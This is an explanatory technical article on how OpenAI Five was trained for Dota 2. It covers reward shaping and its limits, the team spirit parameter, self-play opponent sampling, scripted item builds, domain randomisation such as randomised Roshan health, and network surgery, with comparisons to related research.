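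*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses the condition about endings. In the cyclist's example, the potential can be 9 at the goal because there is only one ending and no discounting. A Dota 2 game can end in many states, so if Φ were a team's lead in gold and did not drop to zero at the end, the agent would earn extra reward for finishing with a gold lead.

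Dota 2 also has opponents, which the 1999 theorem did not cover. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extended the theorem to games with several players, where adding potential-based rewards leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged. Other extra rewards may change them.

### Why the guarantee did not cover OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues based their reward "loosely" on potential-based shaping and state that its guarantees do not apply. They do not list the reasons, but several are apparent from the table and formulas.

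Gold is the clearest example. A hero earned reward for gaining gold and kept that reward even after losing or spending the gold. A hero that gains 100 gold, loses it by dying and gains another 100 collects the reward twice. If the reward had come from a potential based on gold held, the loss would have cancelled the first reward.

Health and buildings come closer to the required form. According to dfarhi, the agent received the increase in its score from one moment to the next, so a hero that lost health and recovered it came out roughly even. But this difference lacks the discount factor. It can be split into two parts:

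Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The part in brackets is potential-based. The rest is a small reward at every step for being in a high-scoring state. This extra reward may matter little in practice. *SAT-MARL* (2020), a study of cooperating agents, also left the discount factor out of its shaping and found that this had a negligible effect in its tests.

OpenAI also departed from potential-based shaping by multiplying the finished rewards by a factor that depended on time. Putting that factor inside Φ would not have broken the guarantee, because a potential may change over time. Subtracting the enemy's average would have been harmless by itself, because the difference between two potentials is also a potential.

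The most important departure from a potential-based reward is that OpenAI Five kept what it had earned for gold, kills and buildings when the game ended. A potential-based reward would have cancelled those earnings at that point. Suppose that after 30 minutes a team can destroy a barracks, but doing so may lower its chance of winning. The barracks is worth 1.3. After the enemy's reward is subtracted, winning is worth 5 and losing −5, so each percentage point of winning chance is worth 0.1. If the game will end soon enough to ignore discounting, the agent gains reward by destroying the barracks even if this lowers its chance of winning by up to 13 percentage points. If the game will end 15 minutes later and the discount horizon is 840 seconds, the figure rises to about 38 points.

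An agent would seldom face so clear a choice, because destroying barracks usually helps a team win. Most of the other events in the table also help, which probably explains why the reward worked. But rewarding events that usually lead to a win is still different from rewarding the win itself. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes this distinction for rewards written by language models, noting that even a bonus an agent can collect only once may change which course of play it prefers. Berner and colleagues saw a small example of the difference when a change to the network raised its win rate but left its shaped reward about the same.

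### Training on wins and losses alone

To find out how much the extra rewards mattered, OpenAI ran a small experiment that trained an agent with a reward only for the result of each game. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a hand-written bot and 254 for the version that beat OG.

Berner and colleagues were surprised that an agent trained without the shaped reward learned to beat the hand-written bot consistently, but it needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward to reach the same skill. From watching it play, they judged that it was less effective early in the game but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

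This pattern makes sense if the result is the only feedback. A fight in the last few minutes often decides the game, so the learning algorithm can connect it with the result fairly easily. An opening mistake may cost a hero some gold, but its effect on the result is harder to detect because thousands of later actions also affect who wins. The shaped reward gives feedback on the mistake within seconds.

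OpenAI also gave the sparse-reward agent a longer discount horizon, one hour instead of the 180 seconds used with the shaped reward. It needed a much longer horizon for a distant win to carry much weight. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away would count for less than a millionth of an immediate one, compared with a little under half with a horizon of an hour. The two agents therefore differed in both reward and horizon, and some of the sparse-reward agent's slower learning may have come from its longer horizon, which makes the learning signal noisier.

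An earlier experiment had a similar result. Before OpenAI Five, the team built a bot for one-against-one Dota 2, with a shaped reward that covered kills and last hits. OpenAI reported in 2018 that a version rewarded only for winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly and stopped improving for a while midway through training. That version reached a semi-professional level, with a TrueSkill rating of 70, while the best bot with the shaped reward reached 90.

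The same post describes a skill that agents learned both with and without a special reward. In creep blocking, a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down, so that they meet the enemy's creeps in a better place. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach this to the one-against-one bot. Later, a team member left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward. In this case the special reward had saved training time but was not necessary.

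In AlphaStar's ablation, by contrast, an agent with no human data and a reward only for the game's result stayed below StarCraft's Very Easy bot. The amounts of training are not comparable, but a difference between the games may also matter. Dota 2, unlike StarCraft II, has units called creeps that attack the enemy base by themselves, so one side can win even when the heroes play very badly.

*Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (2026) offers some theory for this difference. It analyses an agent that has to learn to reach a target point, with a reward that fades with distance from the target. The agent learns quickly when its path ends close to the target, but when the path ends far away, the learning signal is exponentially weak and progress almost stops. The title contrasts this spatial sparsity with reward that merely comes late. By analogy, when a Dota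 2 agent plays itself, the reward comes very late but is always within reach, because one side wins however badly both play.

### The penalty for leaving a lane

One entry in the reward table had a different purpose. Three paths, called lanes, connect the bases, and most of the fighting takes place along them. At one stage of the project, the researchers noticed that their agents tended to stay in one lane as a group of five and fight whatever came towards them. This earned more reward in the short term, but the agents lost the gold and experience available in the other two lanes. Berner and colleagues describe this as a local minimum, a strategy that small changes do not improve even though a very different one would be better. For instance, if one hero leaves the group, the other four may lose the next fight, and training then pushes the agents back towards staying together.

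To force variety, OpenAI assigned every hero to a random subset of the lanes at the start of each training game and penalised it for being elsewhere until a randomly chosen time. The final table lists the penalty as 0.15 per second, so a hero that spent a minute in the wrong lane near the start of a game lost about 9 in reward, more than it could earn by destroying a barracks.

A penalty this large changes which behaviour earns the most reward, so it did more than help the agent learn. OpenAI limited its influence by giving the network each hero's lane assignment as an input and, in matches, setting every assignment to allow all lanes. The agent therefore trained under many different lane assignments and then played without lane restrictions, somewhat as AlphaStar trained with human strategies and then played without being given one.

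When the team later compared training with and without lane assignments, it found that the assignments had provided little benefit and may not have been necessary. It is unclear why the original problem had gone away. OpenAI had changed much else in the meantime, and other forms of randomisation also pushed agents out of fixed habits. The comparison measured only skill, using TrueSkill ratings, so it does not rule out an effect on style, such as how much the heroes spread out.

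The episode shows how hard it is to tell which parts of a hand-written reward matter. The team added a penalty to correct a bad habit, and the habit disappeared. Without the later experiment, the penalty would have seemed essential.

### Faster learning or different play?

The theorem on potential-based shaping concerns the best possible policy, and no agent has come close to playing Dota 2 perfectly. What a real agent learns depends on the course of its training in the time available. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that the theorem guarantees nothing about learning speed, and that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit by sending the agent to explore the wrong places.

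Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some simple learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward has the same effect as starting the agent with Φ as its first estimate of how good each state is. The agent therefore has less to learn if Φ is a good estimate, but has to unlearn it if it is a bad one. The proof does not automatically extend to neural networks. In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) extended the theory to potentials that depend on what the agent has learned so far as well as on the state of the game. They proved that some rewards of this kind prevent an agent from settling on behaviour that earns the extra reward at the expense of the real one.

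Two recent projects tested the practical effect in *Generals.io*, a browser strategy game much simpler than Dota 2. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid, takes territory to produce more soldiers, and wins by capturing the other player's general. As in StarCraft II and Dota 2, fog hides most of the enemy's position.

Straka and Schmid (2025), in *Artificial Generals Intelligence*, first trained an agent to imitate strong players and then improved it by self-play. They shaped its reward with a potential that compared the two players' land, soldiers and castles, weighted 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Without the potential, the agent soon settled on mostly gathering soldiers and attacking, which experienced players could fend off. With it, the agent built up a material advantage and avoided unnecessary risks. The agent trained with shaping won 71.9 per cent of 2,000 games against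 the one trained without it.

In this case shaping changed the agent's style as well as its strength, even though the extra reward had the form that leaves the best policy unchanged. Neither agent was near the best policy after a day or two of training at most on a single processor, so the shaped reward could still change how one of them played.

Longer training reduced the advantage. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a new agent from scratch, without human games and with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. After seven days of training on four processors, it was the strongest player on the game's public ladder. It beat the two highest-rated humans 189–67 and 32–18, and won 22 of 23 games against the 2025 agent.

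Straka and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison of four training runs with the shaped reward and four without it. After 24 hours, the shaped runs led by an average of 150 Elo points, enough to win about 70 per cent of games. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points, or about 63 per cent, and the best run without shaping was ahead of two of the shaped runs. The final agent trained on roughly ten times as much data as these runs, and Straka and colleagues expect the advantage of shaping to narrow further at that scale. They did not report whether the two groups' styles became more alike.

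An agent trained on results alone still needed help at the start, because random play on a full-sized map almost never captures the enemy's general and so rarely earns any reward. Straka and colleagues therefore began with the generals two to six squares apart and increased the distance as the agent improved. This gave the agent early wins to learn from without rewarding anything except winning.

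*Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for agents trained on a more ordinary task, turning a crystal to a target orientation. One group received feedback on every move, and the other received a fixed penalty per move until it reached the target. The second group learned more slowly but performed just as well by the end.

These experiments suggest that shaping mostly speeds up learning when the task is simple enough, or the training long enough, for the unshaped agent to catch up. It can change the style of agents that stop training earlier. Nobody has tested this for OpenAI Five by training an agent on match results alone until it could play professionals. The sparse-reward agent stopped about 100 TrueSkill points short of that level, and further training might have corrected its weak openings.

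There is also less reason to expect agents trained with shaped and unshaped rewards to end up alike in Dota 2. In *Generals.io*, the two rewards have the same best policies, so with enough training both should lead to equally strong play. OpenAI Five was rewarded for gold, kills and buildings in themselves until the end of training, and more training would have made it better at earning that reward. Berner and colleagues thought the shaped reward had probably influenced their agent's style of play.

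## What did the team spirit parameter do?

Team spirit (τ) was a single number that set how much of each hero's reward came from the team's average. OpenAI used it to help assign credit among five heroes acting together. The reward table gave a value to each event but didn't specify how much of a hero's reward should go to its teammates. If one hero freezes an enemy, another wears it down and a third lands the killing blow, the third receives the killer's gold and the reward that comes with it, although the kill needed all three. The learning algorithm already had to work out which of thousands of earlier actions deserved credit for a reward. With a team of five, it also had to work out whose actions they were.

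### Five heroes, one network

A separate copy of the same network, with identical parameters, controlled each hero. Dota 2 teammates share their view of the map, so the copies received nearly identical inputs, plus a marker showing which hero each one controlled. Each copy kept its own memory of the game and chose its own actions.

In June 2018, OpenAI wrote that the heroes' networks had no explicit channel for communication. Irpan (2018) had expected at least some communication, such as telling each hero what the others had just done, and pointed out that team spirit was the only direct encouragement to teamwork. In the final network, however, Berner and colleagues pooled a quarter of the processed inputs across the five copies, so each could respond to the few things that only a teammate's copy received.

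Sharing parameters does not make the heroes cooperate. The policy-gradient update makes an action more likely if the hero that took it then received more reward than predicted. If only a hero's own reward counts, rewarding it for a kill that a teammate needed more makes all five copies more likely to take kills.

### The formula

If ρᵢ is the reward that hero i earns by itself and ρ̄ is the average over the five heroes, the hero's final reward is

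rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 2, another loses 1 and the other three earn nothing, for an average of 0.2. At τ = 0.3, the rewards become 1.46, −0.64, 0.06, 0.06 and 0.06. At τ = 1, every hero gets 0.2. The total is 1 in each case, so team spirit moves reward between teammates without adding any.

In effect, a hero's own reward has a weight of 1 − 0.8τ and each teammate's has a weight of 0.2τ. A hero that gives up 1 unit of its own reward benefits only if its teammates gain more than 5/τ − 4 units in total. The table shows this threshold for several values of τ. The last column is a rough estimate of how much more data a hero needs to detect the effect of its own action, assuming that the action affects only that hero's reward and that the five heroes' rewards otherwise vary independently and by the same amount.

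| τ | Weight of own reward | Weight of each teammate's reward | Teammates' gain that repays a sacrifice of 1 | Data needed, compared with τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No gain is enough | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 12.7 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 6 | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 2.25 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 5 |

The last column shows why OpenAI began with a low τ. At τ = 1, a hero that makes a good attack receives a fifth of the reward, mixed with the results of its four teammates' actions. Berner and colleagues found that a lower τ made the updates less noisy early in training, when the agents were still learning to fight as individuals. By the table's estimate, a little sharing barely increases the data needed, while raising τ from 0.8 to 1 nearly triples it.

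The fourth column shows why OpenAI wanted to end at τ = 1. A Dota 2 team wins or loses together, so a hero should give up its own gold whenever its teammates gain more than it loses. The reward favours every such trade only at τ = 1. dfarhi likewise says OpenAI raised τ to stop heroes from greedily pursuing their own reward when a teammate's situation mattered more.

Raising τ also made a hero's individual rewards worth less to it relative to rewards given to the whole team. At τ = 0, destroying a barracks gave every hero 6, and gaining 1,000 gold gave 6 to the hero that gained it. At τ = 1, the barracks still gave every hero 6, but the gold gave the hero that gained it only 1.2. A higher τ therefore encouraged each hero to attack the enemy's buildings as well as to help its teammates.

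### The schedules and the early test

OpenAI Five's τ rose from 0.3 to 1.0 during training. Accounts from the summer of 2018 give other ranges (0 to 1 in OpenAI's post and 0.2 to 0.97 in dfarhi's note), presumably because the team was still adjusting the schedule.

In Rerun, the later run from scratch, τ stayed at 0.3 for about 13 days. The team then raised it to 0.8 over a day or two, when the agent had a TrueSkill rating of 210. They planned to raise it to 1.0, but Rerun reached the original agent's level first and they stopped training. An agent could therefore reach that strength without fully sharing its rewards. At τ = 0.8, a hero's own reward still counted more than twice as much as any one teammate's.

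Berner and colleagues also compared several values of τ in their usual short runs. Agents with τ = 0 learned fastest up to a TrueSkill rating of about 125, not far above the hand-written bot's. Agents with τ = 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them, and those with 0.5 reached ratings of 150 and 175 fastest.

The best value of τ therefore rose as the agents improved, which fits the reasoning behind the schedule. But these runs cover only early training, when the agents were far weaker than the version that beat the world champions, so they did not test the team's hypothesis that τ = 1 is best late in training. The team also lacked the resources to repeat every experiment, and four runs with identical settings differed by about 2 TrueSkill points.

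### The leftover parameters

Early in its work on team spirit, OpenAI tried choosing τ at random for each training game from a list of four values. Each value had its own set of 128 learned numbers, which the network received to indicate which value applied. OpenAI hoped that a mixture of selfish and selfless games would help the agent explore different styles.

The team soon decided that this was not helping and fixed τ again. Its tools for modifying a network during training could not easily remove an input, so the network kept receiving one of the four sets of numbers, the same one in every game. Those 128 numbers no longer carried any information and only added a constant to the next layer.

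Later, a team member who was debugging a failed modification replaced the 128 numbers with zeros. The altered agent won about 55 per cent of its games against the original. Random changes to a trained network almost always make it worse, and Berner and colleagues found that moving these numbers in other random directions always weakened the agent. They do not know why zeros improved it, since nothing in the design made zero special.

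They think training had missed this improvement because the shaped reward stayed about the same while the win rate rose. The size of the rewards makes this plausible. A win was worth 5 and a loss −5, so turning five losses in every hundred games into wins would raise the average reward for the result by only 0.5, less than the 0.6 given for 100 gold. A slight drop in other rewards could have cancelled the gain, or ordinary variation between games could have hidden it.

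### The Divine Rapier

The Divine Rapier is a valuable item that drops when its owner dies, and any ally or enemy can pick it up. OpenAI added it to the original run on 28 November 2018, after five months of training, and saw no harm. When the team reproduced the training with the final set of items available from the start, the agents' reward and TrueSkill rating fell as they began to use the Rapier. Berner and colleagues describe this as a negative feedback loop. When they repeated the experiment but barred the agents from buying the Rapier, the rating kept rising.

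OpenAI tentatively links the difference to team spirit, because τ had already reached 1 in the original run when the Rapier was added. An item that changes hands makes a hero's future reward more variable, which may have kept the value function from learning to predict it reliably.

The formula shows how τ could matter. Suppose whoever carries the Rapier will earn an extra 3 in individual reward over the next few minutes, but its owner dies and a teammate picks it up. At τ = 0.3, the first hero's expected reward falls by 2.1 and the teammate's rises by 2.1. At τ = 1, neither changes, because both receive the team average. But if an enemy picks up the Rapier, the whole team is worse off at any τ, so a high τ removes only part of the variation in heroes' rewards.

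The original agent was also much more experienced when it first encountered the Rapier, which might have been enough to protect it. Separating the two explanations would require giving an experienced agent the Rapier while τ was still low.

### When sharing reward helps

*Megaverse* (2021) tested team spirit outside Dota 2, on eight simulated tasks, such as exploring a maze and stacking boxes, for teams of two or four agents. The researchers raised τ from 0 to 1 over the first billion steps of training. In seven tasks this made no difference or made the agents perform worse, which the researchers attribute to harder credit assignment. In the eighth, building towers, agents without team spirit competed with each other for reward, and sharing the reward made teams of both sizes build better.

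A stronger case for sharing comes from tasks in which one agent holds something that another needs. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) used a cooking game in which only one chef could supply ingredients. The researchers kept the team's total reward the same and changed only who received the credit for intermediate steps. The chefs learned to cooperate when they shared the credit, but when only the acting chef received it, the supplier largely stopped supplying. Useful ingredient placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per game with one of the rewards tested, and the team's score fell almost to zero.

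In *s^3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with agents that, like OpenAI Five's heroes, were copies of one network. They trained teams of four copies of a small language model. In one task, each copy received a private number, and the team succeeded if any copy submitted the full list in order. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when each copy was rewarded only for its own correct list. The copies rewarded individually learned to wait for their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many ended up never sending them.

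In a second task, the copies searched a maze for an exit that any of them could find alone, and they did about equally well under either reward. Jha and colleagues trained only once under each condition, but the gap in the first task is very large. It confirms that identical parameters are not enough to make agents cooperate when their rewards are separate.

Full sharing is not always best, even when agents need each other. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward agents had to share before they cooperated. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023), an earlier paper on the same idea, compares this to paying into a common fund that is then split equally among everyone. Team spirit works like that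 fund, and differs from the scheme with s only in how it counts the agent's own share.

In one game, seven agents picked apples from patches that would never regrow if stripped bare. In another, apples grew only if some agents spent time cleaning a river. Willis and colleagues began with agents trained on their own rewards and increased the sharing step by step. The agents did best at s = 0.29 in the first game and 0.25 in the second, which correspond to τ of about 0.83 and 0.88. In the first game, the group's total jumped from 295 to 540 when s went from 0.33 to 0.29.

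When Willis and colleagues trained new agents to check these values, both partial and full reward sharing led to cooperation, but partial sharing did better. They suggest that keeping some individual reward makes credit easier to assign and discourages "lazy" agents, which benefit from others' work without doing their share. Their best values are close to 0.8, the value at which Rerun stopped. This may be a coincidence, since the games are very different and Willis and colleagues' agents did not share parameters.

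The evidence on whether fully shared rewards harm learning is mixed. *On Multi-Agent Learning in Team Sports Games* (2019) describes an agent that played two-against-two with a scripted teammate. The agent did not learn useful attack or defence when it was rewarded whenever either teammate gained the ball, but it did when it was rewarded only for gaining the ball itself. *LangMARL* (2026) reports that replacing individual credit with one shared reward clearly lowered performance in two cooperative games.

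*Avalon-M1* (2026), on the other hand, cites results from small StarCraft battles in which agents trained with PPO, shared parameters and only a team reward did as well as agents trained with elaborate estimates of each agent's contribution. The PPO set-up is the closest of those discussed here to OpenAI Five at τ = 1.

### Five cooperators or one optimiser?

At τ = 1, all five heroes receive the same reward, so five agents that each try to help the team would have the same training objective as a single optimiser that controls all five heroes. Rerun never quite reached this point because its τ stayed below 1, where the heroes' rewards still differ.

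At τ = 1, OpenAI Five was trained like a single optimiser, but its five heroes still made decisions separately, using almost the same information. Suppose a team would gain by attacking either of two towers, but only if all five heroes go together. A single controller would pick one and send everyone there. If the heroes each chose at random with even odds, they would all pick the same tower only one time in 16. They could then recover by watching and following each other, but they could not agree in advance.

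Selfless behaviour does not show which description is better. The commentator Blitz said in 2018 that the program played like "five selfless players". In the river game studied by Willis and colleagues, one agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, because it received a share of everyone else's. A hero trained at τ = 1 has no reason to put its own survival above a teammate's, since any hero's death lowers each hero's reward by 0.2.

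A more informative test is to replace some of the copies with players who make decisions differently. Skills that work only when every teammate is a copy should then fail, as they did in Diplomacy, where two separately trained versions of DORA played badly together.

OpenAI tried putting humans and program-controlled heroes on the same team at the April 2019 event where its program beat OG. Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, all well-known Dota 2 personalities, with three program-controlled heroes on each side. OpenAI had never trained the program with human teammates and had assumed a cooperative mode would need dedicated training, so it was surprised by how well the mixed teams worked. Testers said they felt supported by the program's heroes and learned from playing beside them. OpenAI then opened the cooperative mode to the public for four days, and it drew 18,689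 players, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

The heroes could therefore play with teammates that were not copies of themselves. One likely reason is that they could see their teammates' positions and actions, so they could respond without knowing their plans. Random variation in heroes, items and starting strength during training may also have kept them from relying on fixed routines. Dota 2 also seldom requires the exact agreement between players that Diplomacy does.

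This is still weak evidence that the program had learned to cooperate with people as distinct from copies of itself. OpenAI's announcement described impressions and gave no win rates for mixed teams, so it does not show how much strength a team lost when humans replaced some of the copies. Sheever said that her teammate Viper "gave his life for me", apparently trusting that she knew what she was doing when she did not. A considerate partner might do that, but so might a policy that had only played beside copies of itself and treated her as another copy.

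## What human knowledge did OpenAI Five contain if it never imitated anyone?

OpenAI Five did not imitate human replays, but its designers' knowledge of Dota 2 entered through the reward, through scripts that made some of the decisions, and through the way they set up the training games. *More on Dota 2* (2017), OpenAI's post about its earlier one-against-one bot, had described imitation as an obvious first step towards the five-against-five game. The team had already collected 5.8 million expert replays, about six times as many as AlphaStar later learned from.

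### Self-play with one lineage

OpenAI Five played against its latest version in 80 per cent of its training games and against past versions in the rest. Berner and colleagues added a copy to the pool of past versions every ten iterations. At that rate, the main run of about 220,000 iterations would have produced about 22,000 copies, compared with almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league.

Each past version i had a quality score qᵢ, and the system drew it with a probability pᵢ proportional to e^qᵢ. A new copy started with the highest score in the pool. When a past version beat the current agent, its score stayed the same. When it lost, its score fell:

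qᵢ ← qᵢ − η / (N pᵢ)

where N is the number of past versions and η is 0.01. Dividing by pᵢ corrects for uneven sampling, because a version that seldom plays loses more points each time it is beaten. If the current agent beats version i with probability wᵢ, then the average fall in its score, per game against the pool, is

pᵢ × wᵢ × η / (N pᵢ) = η wᵢ / N

The pᵢ cancels, so how fast a version's score falls depends only on how often the agent beats it. Suppose the pool has 100 versions with equal scores. After 20,000 games against the pool, a version that always loses drops by about 2 points, and one that loses half its games drops by about 1. The system then draws the stronger version about 2.7 times as often. Berner and colleagues found that old versions quickly dropped out of use while the agent was improving fast, and that a much wider range of versions stayed in use when progress slowed.

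Like AlphaStar's PFSP, this rule favours opponents that the agent still struggles against. It responds more slowly when the agent forgets how to beat a past version, because OpenAI's scores never rise. That version is chosen more often only as the scores of other versions fall.

A bigger difference from the league is that all of OpenAI Five's opponents were earlier stages of the same network. They were trained to win in general, and none was trained specifically to find the current version's weaknesses. In the one-against-one project, people found some of the bot's weaknesses. The professional Pajkatt beat the bot in 2017 by buying an item called a magic wand unusually early, and OpenAI added his choice of items to those the bot used in training. OpenAI reported in 2018 that another tester kept beating the bot until the team varied the training games more, after which he began to lose. The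 designers learned from these players' games and changed what the bot practised, but they did not train it on the players' moves.

### Decisions the network did not make

Several parts of OpenAI Five's play came from rules that people wrote. Most were left over from the start of the project, when the network controlled only a few actions and scripts handled the rest.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
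| Buying lasting items | Follow a fixed order for each hero |
| Buying consumables, such as healing items | Replace each one after use, until a certain time in the game |
| Buying items for the whole team | Use the network's forecast of which heroes will end the game poorest, since they do this job in human play |
| Improving abilities | Follow a fixed order for each hero |
| Choosing which items to keep ready for use | Keep roughly the most valuable ones |
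| Directing the courier | Follow hand-written rules for carrying items from the shop to the heroes |
| Filtering actions | Remove actions that have no valid target nearby or are still recharging |

Because of the filters, the network did not have to learn when an action was impossible. In the games against OG, it chose among an average of 8.1 of the 30 action types at a time.

The item orders contained more strategy. Berner and colleagues credit Michael Cohen, known as Tortedelini, with providing guides and builds (lists of what to buy and in what order). During training, the system varied these builds by randomly deleting items and inserting others, chosen according to how often people buy them for that hero. Berner and colleagues state that this sampling was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games. However, the expert's builds also contained knowledge gained from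 human games, even though they were not game data.

The team did adapt the scripts to the network. In a Reddit question session in April 2019, OpenAI Five team member nadipity explained that the developers tried different purchases and compared the win rates. The network also influenced the choice of heroes. OpenAI computed the network's forecast of the winner for all 4.9 million possible match-ups between two teams from the pool of 17 heroes. A search program then picked heroes on the assumption that the opponent would make the best replies.

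AlphaStar's nearest equivalent to these lists was the human build order in z, which it followed only in training. In matches, AlphaStar's network decided what to build, while OpenAI Five bought items from a list that people had written, even though it had never imitated a human.

Designers also chose what the network could observe. At each step it received about 16,000 numbers, including the time until Roshan might reappear. It could respond only indirectly to anything the designers left out. Until mid-2018 the inputs did not include the areas covered by Shrapnel, an ability that does damage over a patch of ground. OpenAI observed that heroes learned to walk out of these areas, because their health was falling, but did not learn to avoid entering them.

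### Steering exploration without demonstrations

OpenAI varied its training games so that the agent would meet situations self-play alone seldom produced. It chose both teams' heroes at random and changed their starting level, gold, speed, armour and other statistics. It also varied their items and abilities, and gave them the lane assignments described earlier.

The project first used domain randomisation, which varies properties such as health and speed during training, on its one-against-one bot. In March 2017 an early version of the bot could beat scripted bots but became confused against people. It began to beat people after the team added the randomisation. In an essay, Sahni (2018) cites the technique as evidence that OpenAI did more than have its agent play earlier versions of itself.

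Berner and colleagues found that early training was only about 20 per cent slower with 80 heroes than with 17, even though they tested both agents on a set of just five heroes.

The clearest case of designers steering what the agent explored involves the monster Roshan. As described earlier, agents that met Roshan while they were weak learned to avoid it permanently. Killing it later would have given them the Aegis, which carried a reward of 5 for every hero, but they never received that reward because they stayed away, so it could not change their behavior.

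OpenAI set Roshan's health at random in each training game, anywhere from zero to its normal value. Suppose a weak team can do only a tenth of the damage needed to kill Roshan at normal health. If all values are equally likely, the team can win the fight in about one game in ten. Those wins bring reward, so the team becomes more likely to attack Roshan. The network received Roshan's maximum health as an input, so it could learn to attack a weak Roshan and avoid a strong one. As the team improved, it could kill Roshan at higher health values, and eventually at normal health.

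The designers knew that the fight with Roshan was worth winning and that his health was the obstacle, but nobody showed the agent how to fight him. OpenAI Five had to learn by trial and error much that human replays would have shown, such as when to attack, which hero should take the damage and who should pick up the Aegis. The *Generals.io* agent described earlier got the same kind of help from its designers, who first placed the two generals close together.

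In July 2018, OpenAI announced that the agent could deal with Roshan and with wards (items that reveal part of the map), which many commenters had expected to take another year. Berner and colleagues did not test how the agent would have done if Roshan's health had been fixed during training, so we don't know how much varying it helped.

### Carrying one network through twenty changes

Dota 2 and OpenAI's software kept changing during the ten months of training, and one new version of Dota 2 arrived eight days before the match against OG. In June 2018 Irpan had assumed that adding features such as Roshan would mean training from scratch, though he thought OpenAI might find a way to continue with an existing network. The team did find a way, which it called surgery, and used it more than twenty times.

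The aim of surgery was to change the network's shape without changing its play. If one layer passes 100 numbers to the next and the team wants it to pass 150, surgery adds 50 units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. The new units have no effect on the next layer at first, so the policy assigns the same probabilities as before. Training then moves the outgoing weights away from zero wherever the new units are useful. The incoming weights are random because identical units would receive identical updates and stay identical.

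A new observation works in a similar way. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix W, the enlarged matrix is

Ŵ = [W 0]

with a column of zeros for each new input. In October 2018, for example, the team added information about when Roshan would reappear.

Some changes could not preserve the policy exactly. In August 2018 OpenAI doubled the size of the network's memory, raising the parameter count from 44 million to 157 million. The memory feeds its output back into itself, so the team could not isolate the new units with zero weights. It gave them small random weights and made these as large as it could without noticeably lowering the agent's TrueSkill rating.

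When OpenAI first let the network control buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game for a price, the network used it worse than the earlier script had. Because both teams in self-play misused buyback, the agent began to adapt the rest of its strategy to games played that way. OpenAI therefore introduced new actions and rules in a few games at first, then slowly increased the share to 100 per cent. If the agent's rating fell, the team went back and tried again more slowly.

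The past versions used as opponents also needed surgery. They were frozen and could not relearn anything, so a faulty operation would have left them permanently weaker and lowered the quality of the opponent pool. Some operations on the main network failed without producing an error, and team members in nadipity's session recalled that the agent would suddenly behave very strangely after a restart.

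Raiman, Zhang and Dennison (2019), in *Neural Network Surgery with Sets*, automated part of the surgery. Their program traces which parameters each input affects in the old and new networks, then compares the results to find which parameters can be kept. When they added 12 inputs for each hero to the network that had played OG, the program carried over 98.68 per cent of the parameters. *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that surgery still cannot move a policy between arbitrary network designs, such as from one without memory to one with it.

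### What Rerun shows about path dependence

Surgery preserved whatever the agent had learned, including habits that had suited older rules. OpenAI trained Rerun from random parameters in the final set-up, so it never learned under those older rules. Rerun used about 20 per cent of the original's computation, yet it beat the original in over 98 per cent of their games and was still improving when the team stopped training it.

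The original OpenAI Five plateaued at a lower skill level than Rerun despite far more training, so its strength depended on its training history. Rerun had a simpler schedule of training settings, while the original had gone through many experiments, including frantic changes to its learning rate just before a tournament in August 2018. With only one run of each kind, we can't tell which part of that history caused the gap.

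Another possible cause is loss of plasticity, in which a network becomes worse at learning new things after long training. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, demonstrated it with a series of related prediction tasks from an Atari game. A network that kept its parameters from task to task learned more and more slowly, although a network with fresh parameters could learn every task. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports severe plasticity loss in an agent that moved between Atari games, which is closer to the rule changes OpenAI Five faced.

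Nikishin and colleagues also offer a way to test for the problem. They freeze the part of the network h that produces its final predictions, and add two identical new copies with random parameters, one of which can learn:

prediction = h(old, frozen) + h(new, learning) − h(new, frozen)

The new copies cancel each other out at first, so the predictions do not change, as in surgery. If the agent then improves faster than it would have without the copies, the old parameters were probably limiting its learning. Adding the copies doubled the final score in the game Phoenix but made no difference in Robotank. Nobody has reported trying this method on OpenAI Five.

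The agent's training history may also have affected its style. Until August 2018, each hero had its own courier, which could not die and constantly delivered healing items. OpenAI's *The International 2018 Results* attributes the agent's aggressive style to this rule. The original network trained under the rule for seven weeks and then had to adapt to one vulnerable courier per team, whereas Rerun always had just one. Comparing how aggressively the two played would show whether the original network kept this style after the rule changed, but Berner and colleagues compared only their strength.

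The two networks did end up making similar forecasts of who would win. Berner and colleagues had successive versions of Rerun forecast the winner throughout the first game against OG. As Rerun trained, its forecasts approached those of the original network, even though the two had learned from entirely separate games. The networks also shared a reward, scripts and training conditions, which could have contributed to the similarity.

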